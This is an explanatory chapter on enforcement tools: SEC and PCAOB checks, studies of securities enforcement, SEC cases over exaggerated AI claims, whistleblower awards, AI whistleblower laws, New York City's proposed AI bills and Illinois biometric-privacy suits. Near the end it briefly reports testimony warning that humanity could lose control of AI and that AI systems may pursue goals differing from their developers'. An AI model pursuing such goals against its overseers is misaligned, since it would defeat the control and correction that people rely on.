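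Ayres and Braithwaite anticipated that regulators might become too close to industry, so they proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the same right to take violators to court. US pollution law already does part of this by letting citizens sue polluters when the government does not act.

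## Securities regulators' checks on company disclosures and auditors

Companies that sell shares to the American public report on themselves, as large polluters do. They publish yearly and quarterly accounts, describe their business and its risks, and announce major events. Investors cannot inspect the books themselves, so they rely on others to do it. After accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies, Congress strengthened these checks with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

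### Who checks a public company's disclosures

The chief executive and chief financial officer must sign each annual and quarterly report, certifying that as far as they know it contains no materially false statement. Knowingly signing a false report is a crime, so executives have a reason to ask questions before they sign, and they will find it harder to blame a subordinate later.

An outside auditor checks the yearly accounts against the company's records. This can reveal sales that the company booked too early or debts it left out. At larger companies, the auditor also examines the internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and theft. The company pays the auditor, who examines only a sample of transactions and can miss a well-forged document. The audit does not cover the rest of the annual report, such as a description of how well the company's AI works.

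Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates share markets, read some of the reports that companies file. They can spot a missing explanation, a doubtful accounting method or a figure that conflicts with another filing. They work mainly from documents the company has written, so they may miss a lie that the company tells consistently. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) warns that a review does not guarantee that a disclosure is complete or accurate.

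The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms and can catch careless auditing. This matters because one firm's bad habits can affect hundreds of clients.

### Three hundred readers for 7,400 companies

Sarbanes-Oxley requires the SEC to review each company's disclosures at least once every three years. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program* (2025) found that the SEC met this requirement in the 2023 and 2024 financial years. Just under 300 employees cover more than 7,400 companies. The legal minimum is therefore about 2,500 companies a year, or eight per employee, though the same staff also review documents for share offerings and mergers.

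The SEC must review each company at least once every three years, and it reviews many of them more often. When choosing companies, it must consider six factors, including large corrections to past results and unusually volatile share prices, but it keeps its detailed criteria secret. Companies don't know when a review will come, or whether staff will read the whole report or only the accounts. This uncertainty avoids the weakness of the air monitors whose sampling dates the EPA published in advance.

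A reviewer who finds a problem usually sends a comment letter asking the company to explain, correct or add something. An explanation is often enough. The SEC publishes the letters and replies at least 20 business days after the review ends, so other companies can see what reviewers look for and fix the same problem before they are reviewed.

The programme's weakest part is its record of how staff choose companies to review. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that only one of nine industry offices consistently recorded why it had picked companies for extra reviews. The guidance on the six factors had been in draft since May 2017 and covered only one factor. In a sample of 43 reviews, staff had documented the scope of only about 40%. Experienced managers may well know which companies are risky, as pollution officials in Gujarat seemed to, but nobody can check this without records. The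 Office of Inspector General did not measure how many false statements the reviews missed.

The SEC has two advantages over New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The law sets how often the SEC must review companies' disclosures, so it cannot wait for complaints. It also has a list of the companies it regulates, so it can easily notice when one fails to file an annual report.

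### Inspecting the auditors

Before 2002, American audit firms inspected one another. The profession paid for these peer reviews, which took place every three years even at the largest firms, and critics doubted that they were independent or had much force. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) replaced peer review with its own inspections. Public companies provide most of its funding, and the SEC supervises it. It inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and every three years if they audit fewer.

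Inspectors examine how the auditors reached their conclusions in a selection of the firm's audits, and they evaluate the firm's quality controls. If they find a deficiency in an audit and the firm cannot answer it satisfactorily, they describe it in a public report without naming the client. The firm must do the extra work needed to support its opinion and change how it carries out later audits.

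The PCAOB keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential for twelve months and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problem by then. This resembles the lower levels of an enforcement pyramid, because the firm first gets a private warning and knows what will follow if it does nothing. The four largest audit firms all received such criticisms in their first inspections.

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped that provision. The PCAOB now has a new board and still publishes inspection reports. Six firms are large enough to be inspected every year. In September, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) raised the possibility that the SEC or the new board was trying to dilute the findings for the largest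 firms. Readers cannot tell from the number of findings alone whether a decline reflects better audits or more lenient inspections.

### Whether investors trusted inspected audits more

When a company announces a profit that differs from analysts' forecasts, its share price usually moves. Investors who doubt the figure react less, whether the news is good or bad, so a bigger reaction to a surprise of the same size suggests that they trust the accounts more. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019) used this idea in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* to test the PCAOB's effect on that trust.

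The PCAOB phased in its inspections. It conducted limited inspections of the four largest firms in 2003, began full inspections of all large firms in 2004, and inspected the small firms over three years. The economists could therefore compare companies whose auditors the PCAOB had already inspected with companies whose auditors it had not. For the large audit firms, the comparison group was foreign companies listed on American exchanges, whose auditors the first inspections did not cover.

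The method subtracts any change in the comparison group. Suppose that after inspections begin, the price reaction to a 1% surprise rises from 3.7% to 4.6% in the inspected group and from 3.7% to 3.9% in the other. The estimated effect is:

(4.6 − 3.7) − (3.9 − 3.7) = 0.7 percentage points

The increase of 0.2 that both groups share may come from something else, such as calmer markets.

These figures are invented, but the real estimate was also about 0.7. Before the inspections, a 1% earnings surprise moved the share price by 3.7%. Afterwards it moved the price by about 4.4%, almost a fifth more. The change was weak after the limited inspections and clearer after the full ones.

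Gipper and colleagues found that the increase was not concentrated among former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Those companies should have had the largest increase if investors were regaining confidence simply because the Enron scandal was receding. The effect was even stronger among companies exempt from Sarbanes-Oxley's new audits of internal controls, the other part of the law most likely to have raised trust. Price reactions also rose among clients of small audit firms as inspections spread. This test did not use foreign companies, but its sample was much smaller.

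The study cannot separate the effect of the inspections from that of the new audit standards and penalties that came with them. It also measures investors' confidence in the accounts, which could rise even if the accounts were no more accurate. Gipper and colleagues cite other research in which inspections improved audits of internal controls, so false reassurance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Two of the three economists had worked with the PCAOB, one as a research fellow and the other as an adviser.

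The reform in Gujarat changed who chose and paid the auditors as well as who checked them, whereas American companies continued to choose and pay theirs. The American result therefore suggests that outside inspection can help even when auditors depend on their clients for business, at least if the inspector can punish an audit firm that is too lenient.

### The same rules in 26 European countries

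Two European Union directives together tightened the rules on insider trading, market manipulation and company reporting. Every member state had to adopt them, but each wrote them into national law on its own timetable and decided how to supervise companies and punish violations. *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2011) compared 26 countries as the rules took effect.

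They measured liquidity, meaning how easily and cheaply investors can trade a share. Traders who fear that others know more than they do demand a wider gap between buying and selling prices, so better disclosure should make trading cheaper. Each directive increased liquidity by around 10% and cut trading costs by between $130,000 and $430,000 a year for an average company.

The benefits were larger in countries that implemented and enforced the directives more strictly, and in countries whose regulation was already good. Countries where both were weak gained nothing. Stricter implementation made a significant difference only where earlier regulation had been strong. The common rules therefore widened the differences between European markets, probably because the problems that had weakened earlier regulation, such as political pressure or a lack of money, also weakened the new rules.

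The evidence that the directives raised liquidity is stronger than the evidence about why some countries gained more. National legislatures adopted the rules at different times for mostly procedural reasons, so unrelated events are unlikely to have improved each market just as its law took effect. But the countries that enforced strictly did not do so by chance. They may also have had better courts or more experienced investors, either of which could have made the rules work better.

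Christensen and colleagues also found that markets responded to better supervision before regulators had brought their first cases, apparently because investors and companies changed their expectations once a credible system was in place. This is encouraging for a regulator that has brought few cases, though it depends on people believing that cases will come. The study did not measure the full costs of the directives, so countries that gained no liquidity may have been worse off.

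### Written powers against staff and budgets

Economists and lawyers have argued for two decades about whether public agencies or private lawsuits contribute more to share markets. *What Works in Securities Laws?* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 2006) begins with a Dutch case from the late 1980s. The bank ABN Amro sold bonds backed by a German group, Co-op AG, whose audited accounts lawfully left out 214 affiliated companies with debts of 1.5 billion marks. When newspapers published bad news about the group, the bonds collapsed and investors sued the bank. After long litigation, the Dutch courts held the bank liable because it should have done its own investigation.

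Clearer rules might have made that lawsuit cheaper or unnecessary. To test this, the economists asked a lawyer in each of 49 countries what the law required when a company first sold shares to the public. They turned the answers into three scores between 0 and 1.

The disclosure score covers six requirements, such as revealing executives' pay and deals with insiders. The liability score is higher the more easily investors can recover losses. A country gets full marks if investors need to prove only that the sales document was misleading, and one third if they must also prove negligence. The public enforcement score measures the regulator's formal position, including its independence, its power to demand documents and the criminal penalties available.

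Countries with high disclosure and liability scores had larger share markets. An increase in the disclosure score roughly equal to the gap between the Dutch and US scores was associated with 52% more listed companies per person. When La Porta and colleagues tested all three scores together, disclosure was statistically significant for all seven of their measures of market development, liability for three and public enforcement for none. They concluded that securities laws work mainly by helping private parties protect themselves.

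Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, objected that a legal power is worth little if nobody uses it. They measured public enforcement by the regulator's staff per million people and its budget relative to the size of the economy. Some countries rank differently on these measures than on formal powers. France scored high on formal powers (0.77), but its regulator's budget was only about a third of the average. The Netherlands scored slightly below average on powers but well above average on resources.

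The new measure reversed the result for public enforcement. Staffing was significantly related to market size in 19 of the 20 main comparisons, and budgets were in all of them. A large increase in a typical regulator's budget (one standard deviation) was associated with a share market nearly twice as big. The disclosure score still predicted market size well, but the liability score was rarely significant and often showed the opposite of the expected relationship.

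La Porta and colleagues had also tested staff numbers and found no effect, but they appear to have used the total number of employees without adjusting for the size of the country. A regulator with 500 staff for 50 million people looks stronger by total staff than one with 200 for 5 million, but the second has four times as many staff per person.

Neither measure is good evidence of causation. Rich share markets can pay for large regulators, and their investors will demand protection, so Jackson and Roe thought causation probably ran both ways. Their main samples had at most 38 countries, and a few unusual ones strongly affected the results. Nigeria's reported budget, relative to its economy, was four times that of the United States, and they wondered whether a decimal point had been misplaced. When they gave extreme cases less weight, staffing was significant in only eight of the 20 comparisons.

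Staff and money are also inputs, and a regulator could waste a large budget. The United States and Britain had similar resources, but American regulators imposed more formal penalties, while British regulators relied more on other kinds of supervision.

The two sides disagree less about disclosure than their conclusions suggest. La Porta and colleagues treat disclosure rules as helping private enforcement, because investors can use the information and sue if it is wrong. Jackson and Roe point out that public agencies usually write those rules and punish companies that ignore them. Investors are also more likely to sue after the SEC has brought a case. A strong result for disclosure rules therefore cannot show whether public or private enforcement made companies disclose.

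In *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Jackson and Jeffery Zhang accept that comparisons across countries are poorly suited to establishing cause, but argue that newer studies with better data favour public enforcement. Jackson is defending his own side of an earlier argument, but the European and PCAOB results are consistent with this view.

New York's hiring-audit law would score fairly well on an index of formal powers, because it carries daily fines and DCWP probably has subpoena power. It would score much lower if the index measured the staff working on the law or the cases they have brought.

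### SEC cases over claims about AI

Companies sometimes exaggerate their use of AI to attract customers or investors, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024 the SEC settled cases with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had told clients that it used machine learning on their personal data to choose investments, but the SEC found that it had never built the software to do so. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

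SEC examiners learned in 2021 that Delphia was not using its clients' data as advertised, but the firm kept making similar claims until 2023.

In June 2024, the SEC accused the founder of Joonko, a start-up that said it used AI to help employers find diverse candidates, of raising at least $21 million by lying about its customers and revenue.

In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice software for drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that its product removed the need for staff to take orders, but most orders still needed human help. It had also failed for a time to disclose that the technology belonged to another company. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's finances and cooperation. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that he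 told investors the app's AI completed purchases, when workers overseas were completing them.

To prove these cases, the SEC needed to show only that the software did not exist, belonged to someone else or relied on people. It did not have to judge whether an algorithm was accurate or fair. Proving that a real hiring tool is less fair than its maker says would be much harder.

Only Presto was subject to all four layers of checking for public companies. Joonko and Nate were private, so the SEC did not review yearly reports from them and the PCAOB did not inspect their auditors. In cases like these, the SEC depends more on tips from investors, former employees and other insiders, some of whom may hope for a whistleblower award.

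### Investors and rejected applicants

Investors can punish a company they distrust by paying less for its shares. Some economists have argued that this makes disclosure laws unnecessary, because if buyers assume the worst about anything a company keeps quiet, every company with better news than that has a reason to publish it. This can fail, as it did in the Dutch bond case, where investors bought the bonds without knowing that 214 companies were missing from the accounts. But once the truth came out, the price fell, and the buyers knew what they had lost and whom to sue.

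Rejected applicants have no comparable market, because they do not pay the employer and most people who need a job will not withdraw because an employer's website lacks a bias audit. Because of null compliance, they also cannot safely assume the worst when an audit is missing. An employer that publishes an honest audit gets no higher price for it.

Securities regulators get help that DCWP cannot expect. Analysts and investors study company accounts because they can make money by noticing an error, and honest companies gain when investors believe their auditors. If a listed vendor of hiring software told investors that its product had passed every bias audit and hid the ones it failed, the SEC might bring a case. It would protect people who had bought the vendor's shares but do little for the applicants its software had rejected.

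Employers that buy hiring software are the closest equivalent to investors, since they can refuse to pay for a product they distrust. Employers worried about discrimination claims may want a vendor with good audits, but those that would rather not know their software's impact ratios have little reason to demand a stricter auditor.

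## Whistleblower awards, from fraud against the government to AI

Employees and contractors often know about violations that applicants, investors and inspectors cannot see. A recruiter knows whether her employer ranks applicants with software and how much weight managers give the score. An outsider who finds no bias audit on the employer's website needs both facts to tell whether the employer has broken Local Law 144. The recruiter could email them to New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), but she has little to gain and could lose her job.

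### What speaking up costs

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. The Senate committee that drafted the SEC's award programme called this risk "career suicide" (quoted in Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*).

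An employee who considered only money would report a violation if:

*s* × *q* × *f* > *r* × *w*

Here *s* is the whistleblower's share of the penalty, *q* is the chance that the report leads to a penalty the government collects, and *f* is the size of that penalty. The chance of retaliation is *r*, and *w* is the income the employee would lose. Without an award, *s* is zero, so the employee never gains financially by reporting.

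Suppose an engineer earns $200,000 a year and sees a 30% chance that reporting will cost her a year's pay, an expected loss of $60,000. If she would receive 30% of the penalty, and her report has a 20% chance of producing one, the penalty has to exceed:

$60,000 ÷ (0.3 × 0.2) = $1,000,000

Laws against retaliation reduce the expected loss. If they halved it, a $500,000 penalty would be enough. Few people do this calculation, and many report because they think it is the right thing to do. But the calculation shows why an award programme attached to small fines may attract few insiders.

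### How the SEC pays for tips

Congress created the SEC's award programme in 2010. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), to qualify, a whistleblower must provide original information before the SEC asks for it, and the information must lead to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The SEC then pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects. Original information can include a person's own analysis, so the whistleblower does not have to work for the company.

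The SEC posts a notice when a case passes the $1 million threshold, and people who think their tips contributed can apply for an award. Staff make a preliminary decision before the Commission issues a final order. Penalties from securities violators finance the award fund, which held about $319 million in September 2025.

The whistleblower's share depends mainly on how much their information and later help contributed to the case. But if the largest possible award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and the whistleblower did nothing wrong, the SEC normally pays the full 30%. A tip that leads to $10 million in collected sanctions would then earn $3 million.

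In the 2025 financial year, the SEC received about 27,000 tips, awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and denied awards to 275 others. These figures do not give the odds that a new tip will earn an award, because cases often take years and most of the people who received awards in 2025 had sent their tips much earlier.

Total awards had been much higher, at $600 million in 2023 and $255 million in 2024, according to Wang. In the first quarter of the 2026 financial year, the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Awards later recovered and more than doubled over the full year, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

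A few large awards can raise the average well above what most whistleblowers receive. By August the SEC had awarded about $88 million to 25 people, and three of them received almost 90% of it. The average award was about $3.5 million, nearly three times the 2025 average, although Wang describes it as a historic low. The typical award was small, with 14 of the 25 people receiving less than $500,000.

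The pool for future awards has also shrunk. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in the 2026 financial year and obtained about $1.1 billion. Even if whistleblowers had prompted every case and the SEC had collected every dollar, a 30% share would be about $330 million, little more than half of what the SEC awarded in 2023. An award programme does little to raise *p*, the probability of punishment, if the agency stops bringing cases.

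### Suing on the government's behalf

An SEC whistleblower has to wait for the agency to act, but the False Claims Act lets a private person file the lawsuit, known as a *qui tam* suit. Congress passed the act in 1863 to stop contractors from cheating the Union army. It covers people and companies that knowingly overcharge the federal government or avoid paying it what they owe. A losing defendant owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

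Most filers are current or former employees, though competitors and data analysts can also sue. The whistleblower files the complaint in secret and gives the evidence to the Justice Department, which has 60 days to investigate and often gets extensions that last for years. If the department joins the case, it takes the lead and the whistleblower usually receives 15% to 25% of the recovery. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone for 25% to 30% of any recovery.

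Suppose a hospital overcharges Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, by $10 million. A court could order the hospital to pay $30 million in damages. The whistleblower would receive $6 million at a 20% share if the government joined the case, or $9 million at a 30% share if it didn't. But suing alone is much riskier. The government has joined only about a fifth to a quarter of cases, and those cases have produced most of the money.

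In the 2024 financial year, whistleblowers filed 979 *qui tam* suits. *Qui tam* cases accounted for more than $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion the Justice Department recovered under the Act that year.

Critics have long argued that the arrangement is unconstitutional. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed, ruling that a *qui tam* whistleblower exercises government power without being properly appointed. Other courts had rejected that argument.

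The False Claims Act would not apply to an ordinary employer that skipped its bias audit, because the government has lost no money. It could apply if a vendor sold hiring software to a federal agency and falsely claimed that the software had been audited. New York State has a similar law that covers fraud against local governments, so a vendor that deceived New York City in the same way could be sued under that law.

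### Whether money brings out more reports

Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how each fraud in their sample came to light and found that people with no formal responsibility for finding fraud often exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the cases that outsiders or staff brought to public attention, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Journalists and industry regulators also exposed many.

The economists compared health care with other industries to see whether money mattered. The government buys so much health care that employees there can often file *qui tam* suits, while employees elsewhere usually cannot. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries.

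A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but the industries differ in other ways. A nurse or billing clerk may recognise a false bill more easily than an accountant recognises a false valuation. The sample also contains only frauds that somebody exposed, and it ends before the SEC's current programme began, so it is not direct evidence of how well that programme works.

More reports are useful mainly if they lead companies to behave better. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, the economist Jetson Leder-Luis tested whether they do, using several large *qui tam* cases about Medicare. One case concerned the extra money Medicare pays hospitals for unusually expensive patients. Some hospitals had raised their list prices sharply, which made ordinary patients look expensive enough to qualify.

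Leder-Luis compared spending on the kinds of care disputed in the lawsuits with spending on other care, before and after whistleblowers came forward. The comparison should filter out changes that affected all of Medicare, such as an ageing population. Spending on the disputed care fell, and the savings over the following years were several times larger than the settlements.

A fall this large means the cases also changed the conduct of companies other than those that paid. But Medicare rewrote its rules on payments for expensive patients while the hospital cases were under way, so fear of lawsuits cannot explain all of that part of the saving. Large, successful cases also probably deter more than typical ones. For a law like New York's, the result is encouraging only if an insider's report would lead to a public case that other employers hear about.

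### Paying people to film idling trucks

New York City already pays people who report trucks and buses for idling too long, a violation that any passer-by can see. The limit is generally three minutes, or one minute beside a school. A resident can film a vehicle idling for longer than that and send the video to the city's Department of Environmental Protection, along with the time, the place and the company's name.

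The resident receives a quarter of any fine the city collects. The usual fine for a first offence has been $350, so the payment is $87.50. When the department chose not to pursue a complaint, the resident could bring the case before the city's administrative tribunal and keep half, much as a *qui tam* whistleblower can continue a case without the Justice Department.

After the city strengthened the scheme in 2018, residents went on to file tens of thousands of complaints a year. A few people treated filing almost as a job and earned large sums. Drivers confronted and sometimes assaulted people filming. Delivery and bus companies objected to what they saw as bounty hunting, and city politicians and officials proposed smaller payments or rules for participants' behavior.

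The number of complaints shows that many people will report a violation for less than $100 when the evidence is easy to collect and the offender is a stranger. It doesn't show that trucks idle less, because complaints could also rise if more people filmed the same number of trucks. The city also had to pay for the department to review every video.

A similar bounty could work for bias-audit violations that anyone can see online. A quarter of the $375 fine for a first violation would be about $94, slightly more than the payment for reporting a truck. Most published audits lack the date the organisation began using its tool, and people would probably start reporting such omissions within days.

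Most of those fines would fall on employers that had published an audit, however flawed. Null compliance would protect employers that had published nothing, so some employers might take their audits down. Only someone who has seen how an employer uses its software could reliably report the more serious violation, which is failing to publish a required audit.

### Twelve thousand tips from two people

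Critics of whistleblower awards worry that they will overwhelm an agency with worthless reports. The SEC has had this problem to some extent. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips it received in the 2025 fiscal year, and more than 14,000 the year before.

The SEC can permanently bar someone who makes three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in 2025. Because the penalty applies only to award claims, it may do little to stop someone who keeps sending tips without claiming an award. A smaller agency with no system for sorting tips would have much more trouble handling two such people than the SEC would.

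*Qui tam* suits have a stronger filter. Whistleblowers need a lawyer, and most of these lawyers take a share of the award instead of an hourly fee, so they have reason to turn away weak cases. The government can also ask a court to dismiss a suit over the whistleblower's objection. Defendants still pay legal fees in cases that get past these checks and fail.

DCWP has so far received too few complaints about hiring software. A surge of poor tips would be a nuisance, but the agency is far from overwhelmed. It would still need staff who could recognise a useful tip.

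An award that grows with the penalty also gives an insider a reason to wait while the violation gets worse. The SEC responds by paying less to whistleblowers who delay without good reason, and it reduced eight awards for this in 2025. It reduced another four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Under New York's law, fines for each day of unlawful software use would create the same temptation to wait.

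### Going to the agency first

Companies also fear that employees will go straight to the government with problems a manager could have fixed quickly. The SEC does not require whistleblowers to report internally, but it can pay more to those who do and less to those who interfere with the company's reporting system. In 2025, it did not reduce any award for interference. In earlier years, it reported that most employees who won awards had first raised their concerns inside the company.

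That evidence suggests that the prospect of a large award does not usually stop employees from reporting to their managers first. But it comes from people who won awards, and employees whose companies fixed the problem after an internal report may never have contacted the SEC.

Badly drafted legal protection may discourage internal reports more than the awards do. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the anti-retaliation rules in the 2010 law protect only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only her manager has to rely on other laws. A careful lawyer would therefore advise her to contact the SEC before she tells the company, or at the same time.

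### Small penalties, small awards

Awards work poorly for laws with low fines. Even a full year of violations of New York City's hiring-audit law would bring a fine of $547,500, which is below the SEC's threshold for an award. Without that threshold, a 30% award would be about $164,000, but a more typical case might cover far fewer days. In the earlier example of 15 days of use, 30% of the $21,225 fine would be about $6,400, and few people would risk their careers for that amount.

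The SEC's cases over exaggerated claims about AI have the same problem. The settlements with Delphia and Global Predictions were each too small on their own for an award. A whistleblower can also go unpaid in a case that passes the threshold. In 2025 the SEC recognised a whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and saved its staff considerable time, but it paid nothing at the time because it had collected no money.

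A legislature could avoid this problem by paying a fixed minimum award from a fund that pools the fines from many cases. It would have to decide how much to pay for a report that reveals a serious violation but brings in little money. If the fund pays out more than it collects in fines, it will eventually need taxpayers' money.

Very small payments may be worse than none. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel surveyed more than 2,000 employees about hypothetical misconduct. They found that money could be unnecessary or counterproductive when people felt a strong moral duty to report, but could help more when the misconduct did not offend them much. A missing bias audit probably would not offend most employees much, so the size of the award matters more. People might act differently with a job at stake than they say they would in a survey.

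### Protection without payment for AI workers

Most laws and bills for AI whistleblowers offer protection from retaliation but no money. California's SB 53 mainly requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage safety. It also bars those developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

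SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A proposal in the Colorado General Assembly combined similar monthly updates with a right for workers to sue AI developers.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive is broader. It protects employees, contractors and job applicants, among others. It requires employers with at least 50 workers to set up internal reporting channels, and it makes an employer accused of retaliation prove that it acted for another reason. The directive has applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It doesn't require governments to pay whistleblowers.

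Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025, with supporters from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors across the AI industry who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or dangers to public safety, either to the government or inside the company. Those who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, where they could win back their jobs and twice their lost pay, but the bill offers no awards for reporting.

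Unlike an award, protection applies even if no penalty follows. But the employee usually has to lose her job before she can claim anything, then spend time and money proving why she lost it. Even if she wins the job back, no other company has to hire her. In the earlier inequality, protection reduces what an employee loses by reporting but adds no benefit, so someone who cares only about money will still stay silent. Protection may be enough for people who already want to speak.

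OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how hard such cases can be to classify. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reported that OpenAI accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, although talking to METR was part of his job.

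An award programme might not have helped these employees. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR, a private evaluator, is none of these. The SEC pays only people who bring it their information. Employees who share concerns with a private evaluator or a newspaper can therefore take the same professional risk as a government informant without the same protection or any prospect of payment.

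### New York asks AI workers to come forward

New York State began appealing to AI workers in September 2026. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes an alert in which Attorney General Letitia James invites anyone with inside knowledge to use her office's whistleblower portal, anonymously if they wish. The alert does not name a company or investigation, or mention an award.

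James can already act on tips about weak data security, fraud or hacking. From January 2027 she can also sue large developers that break the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety disclosures. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that barred retaliation against employees who reported serious risks. New York's general labour law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation or a substantial danger to public safety.

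An appeal like this costs little and could reach people who did not know the attorney general wanted to hear from them. Anonymous sources can still be identified, though. If only five people attended a meeting, the company may be able to guess who talked from an investigator's questions about it.

The New York City Council went further a week later. Its speaker, Julie Menin, unveiled a package of AI bills that would pay whistleblowers who report violations, according to *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026). Other bills would require outside validation of AI systems sold in the city and let residents sue over some harms. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* describes the awards as a pilot programme, the first of its kind in the country.

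Menin, who once ran DCWP, argues that a city should act when the federal government does not, and that regulation makes people trust AI products more. She says in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) that the public learned about the dangers of AI because of whistleblowers, and that they deserve to be "protected, rewarded and heard".

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, supports protecting employees and contractors who report genuine public safety concerns in good faith. But in testimony to the Council, it opposes the whistleblower bounty and the right to sue in two of the bills, Introductions 2600 and 2605, arguing that they could encourage speculative litigation and raise costs without making AI safer (Tomkowitz, 2026). It also objects that several of the bills would require companies to meet standards that do not yet exist.

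The complaint about unwritten standards is a good argument for delaying awards. An employee can recognise a false invoice or a missing audit, but neither she nor the official who reads her tip can know whether a model fails a test that the city has not defined. The risk of speculative tips is less clear. Whistleblowers who are paid only when the city collects a penalty have little reason to send hopeless tips, but tips are easy to send, and the SEC's figures show that a few people will send enormous numbers of them. The Chamber's criticism applies more to *qui tam* suits, which force defendants to respond in court, than to a system in which the agency decides which tips to pursue.

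Whistleblowers from leading AI companies opened the Council's hearing on 5 October, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation that also testified. The Chief reports that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, called the industry's approach "extremely reckless" and said that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, warned about AI systems whose goals differ from their developers'.

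An award tied to penalties would pay nothing for testimony like this, however important, unless the conduct also broke a law. It would suit an employee who knew that a company had hidden a required incident report or lied about a safety test. To extend awards to other conduct, the Council would first have to make that conduct illegal. It would also have to set fines large enough that a share of one is worth the risk to someone with an AI researcher's salary.

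## Private lawsuits over biometric data and hiring algorithms

Most whistleblowers need an agency to bring the case, but a private right of action lets people sue a company themselves for violating their rights and keep the damages. Illinois created such a right in its 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act, which has led to some of the largest privacy settlements in the United States.

### A scanned finger and a missing signature

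Illinois legislators passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act after Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt and its customers wondered who would get their fingerprints. The act covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before a private company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and may not sell it.

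A company that breaks these rules negligently owes each person $1,000 or their actual loss, whichever is greater. If it acted intentionally or recklessly, the minimum is $5,000. A court can also make the company pay a winning plaintiff's legal fees, which gives lawyers a reason to represent people who could not otherwise afford them. The act does not assign any agency to enforce it.

Many of the suits concern employees who clock in with a finger or hand scan. These workers already have most of the evidence they need, since an employee knows that she scanned her finger and whether she signed a form first. She can also bring a class action on behalf of all the colleagues who used the same scanner. Employers can therefore face a high probability of punishment even without inspections.

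### One violation or thousands

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an amusement park that had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for his season pass without a written release. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled unanimously that she did not have to show any further injury, such as identity theft, rejecting companies' long-standing argument that a missing form hurt nobody. It also noted that private suits were the only way to enforce the act. Most years in the act's first decade brought only a handful of suits, but people then began filing hundreds a year.

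*Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) raised the stakes much further. A manager at the restaurant chain White Castle had to scan her finger to see her pay stubs. The court ruled 4–3 that a company breaks the law with every scan it makes without consent, and not only with the first. Suppose an employer has 200 workers who clock in and out on 250 days a year. If the law counts one violation per worker, the employer owes:

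200 × $1,000 = $200,000

If it counts every scan, one year costs:

200 × 2 × 250 × $1,000 = $100 million

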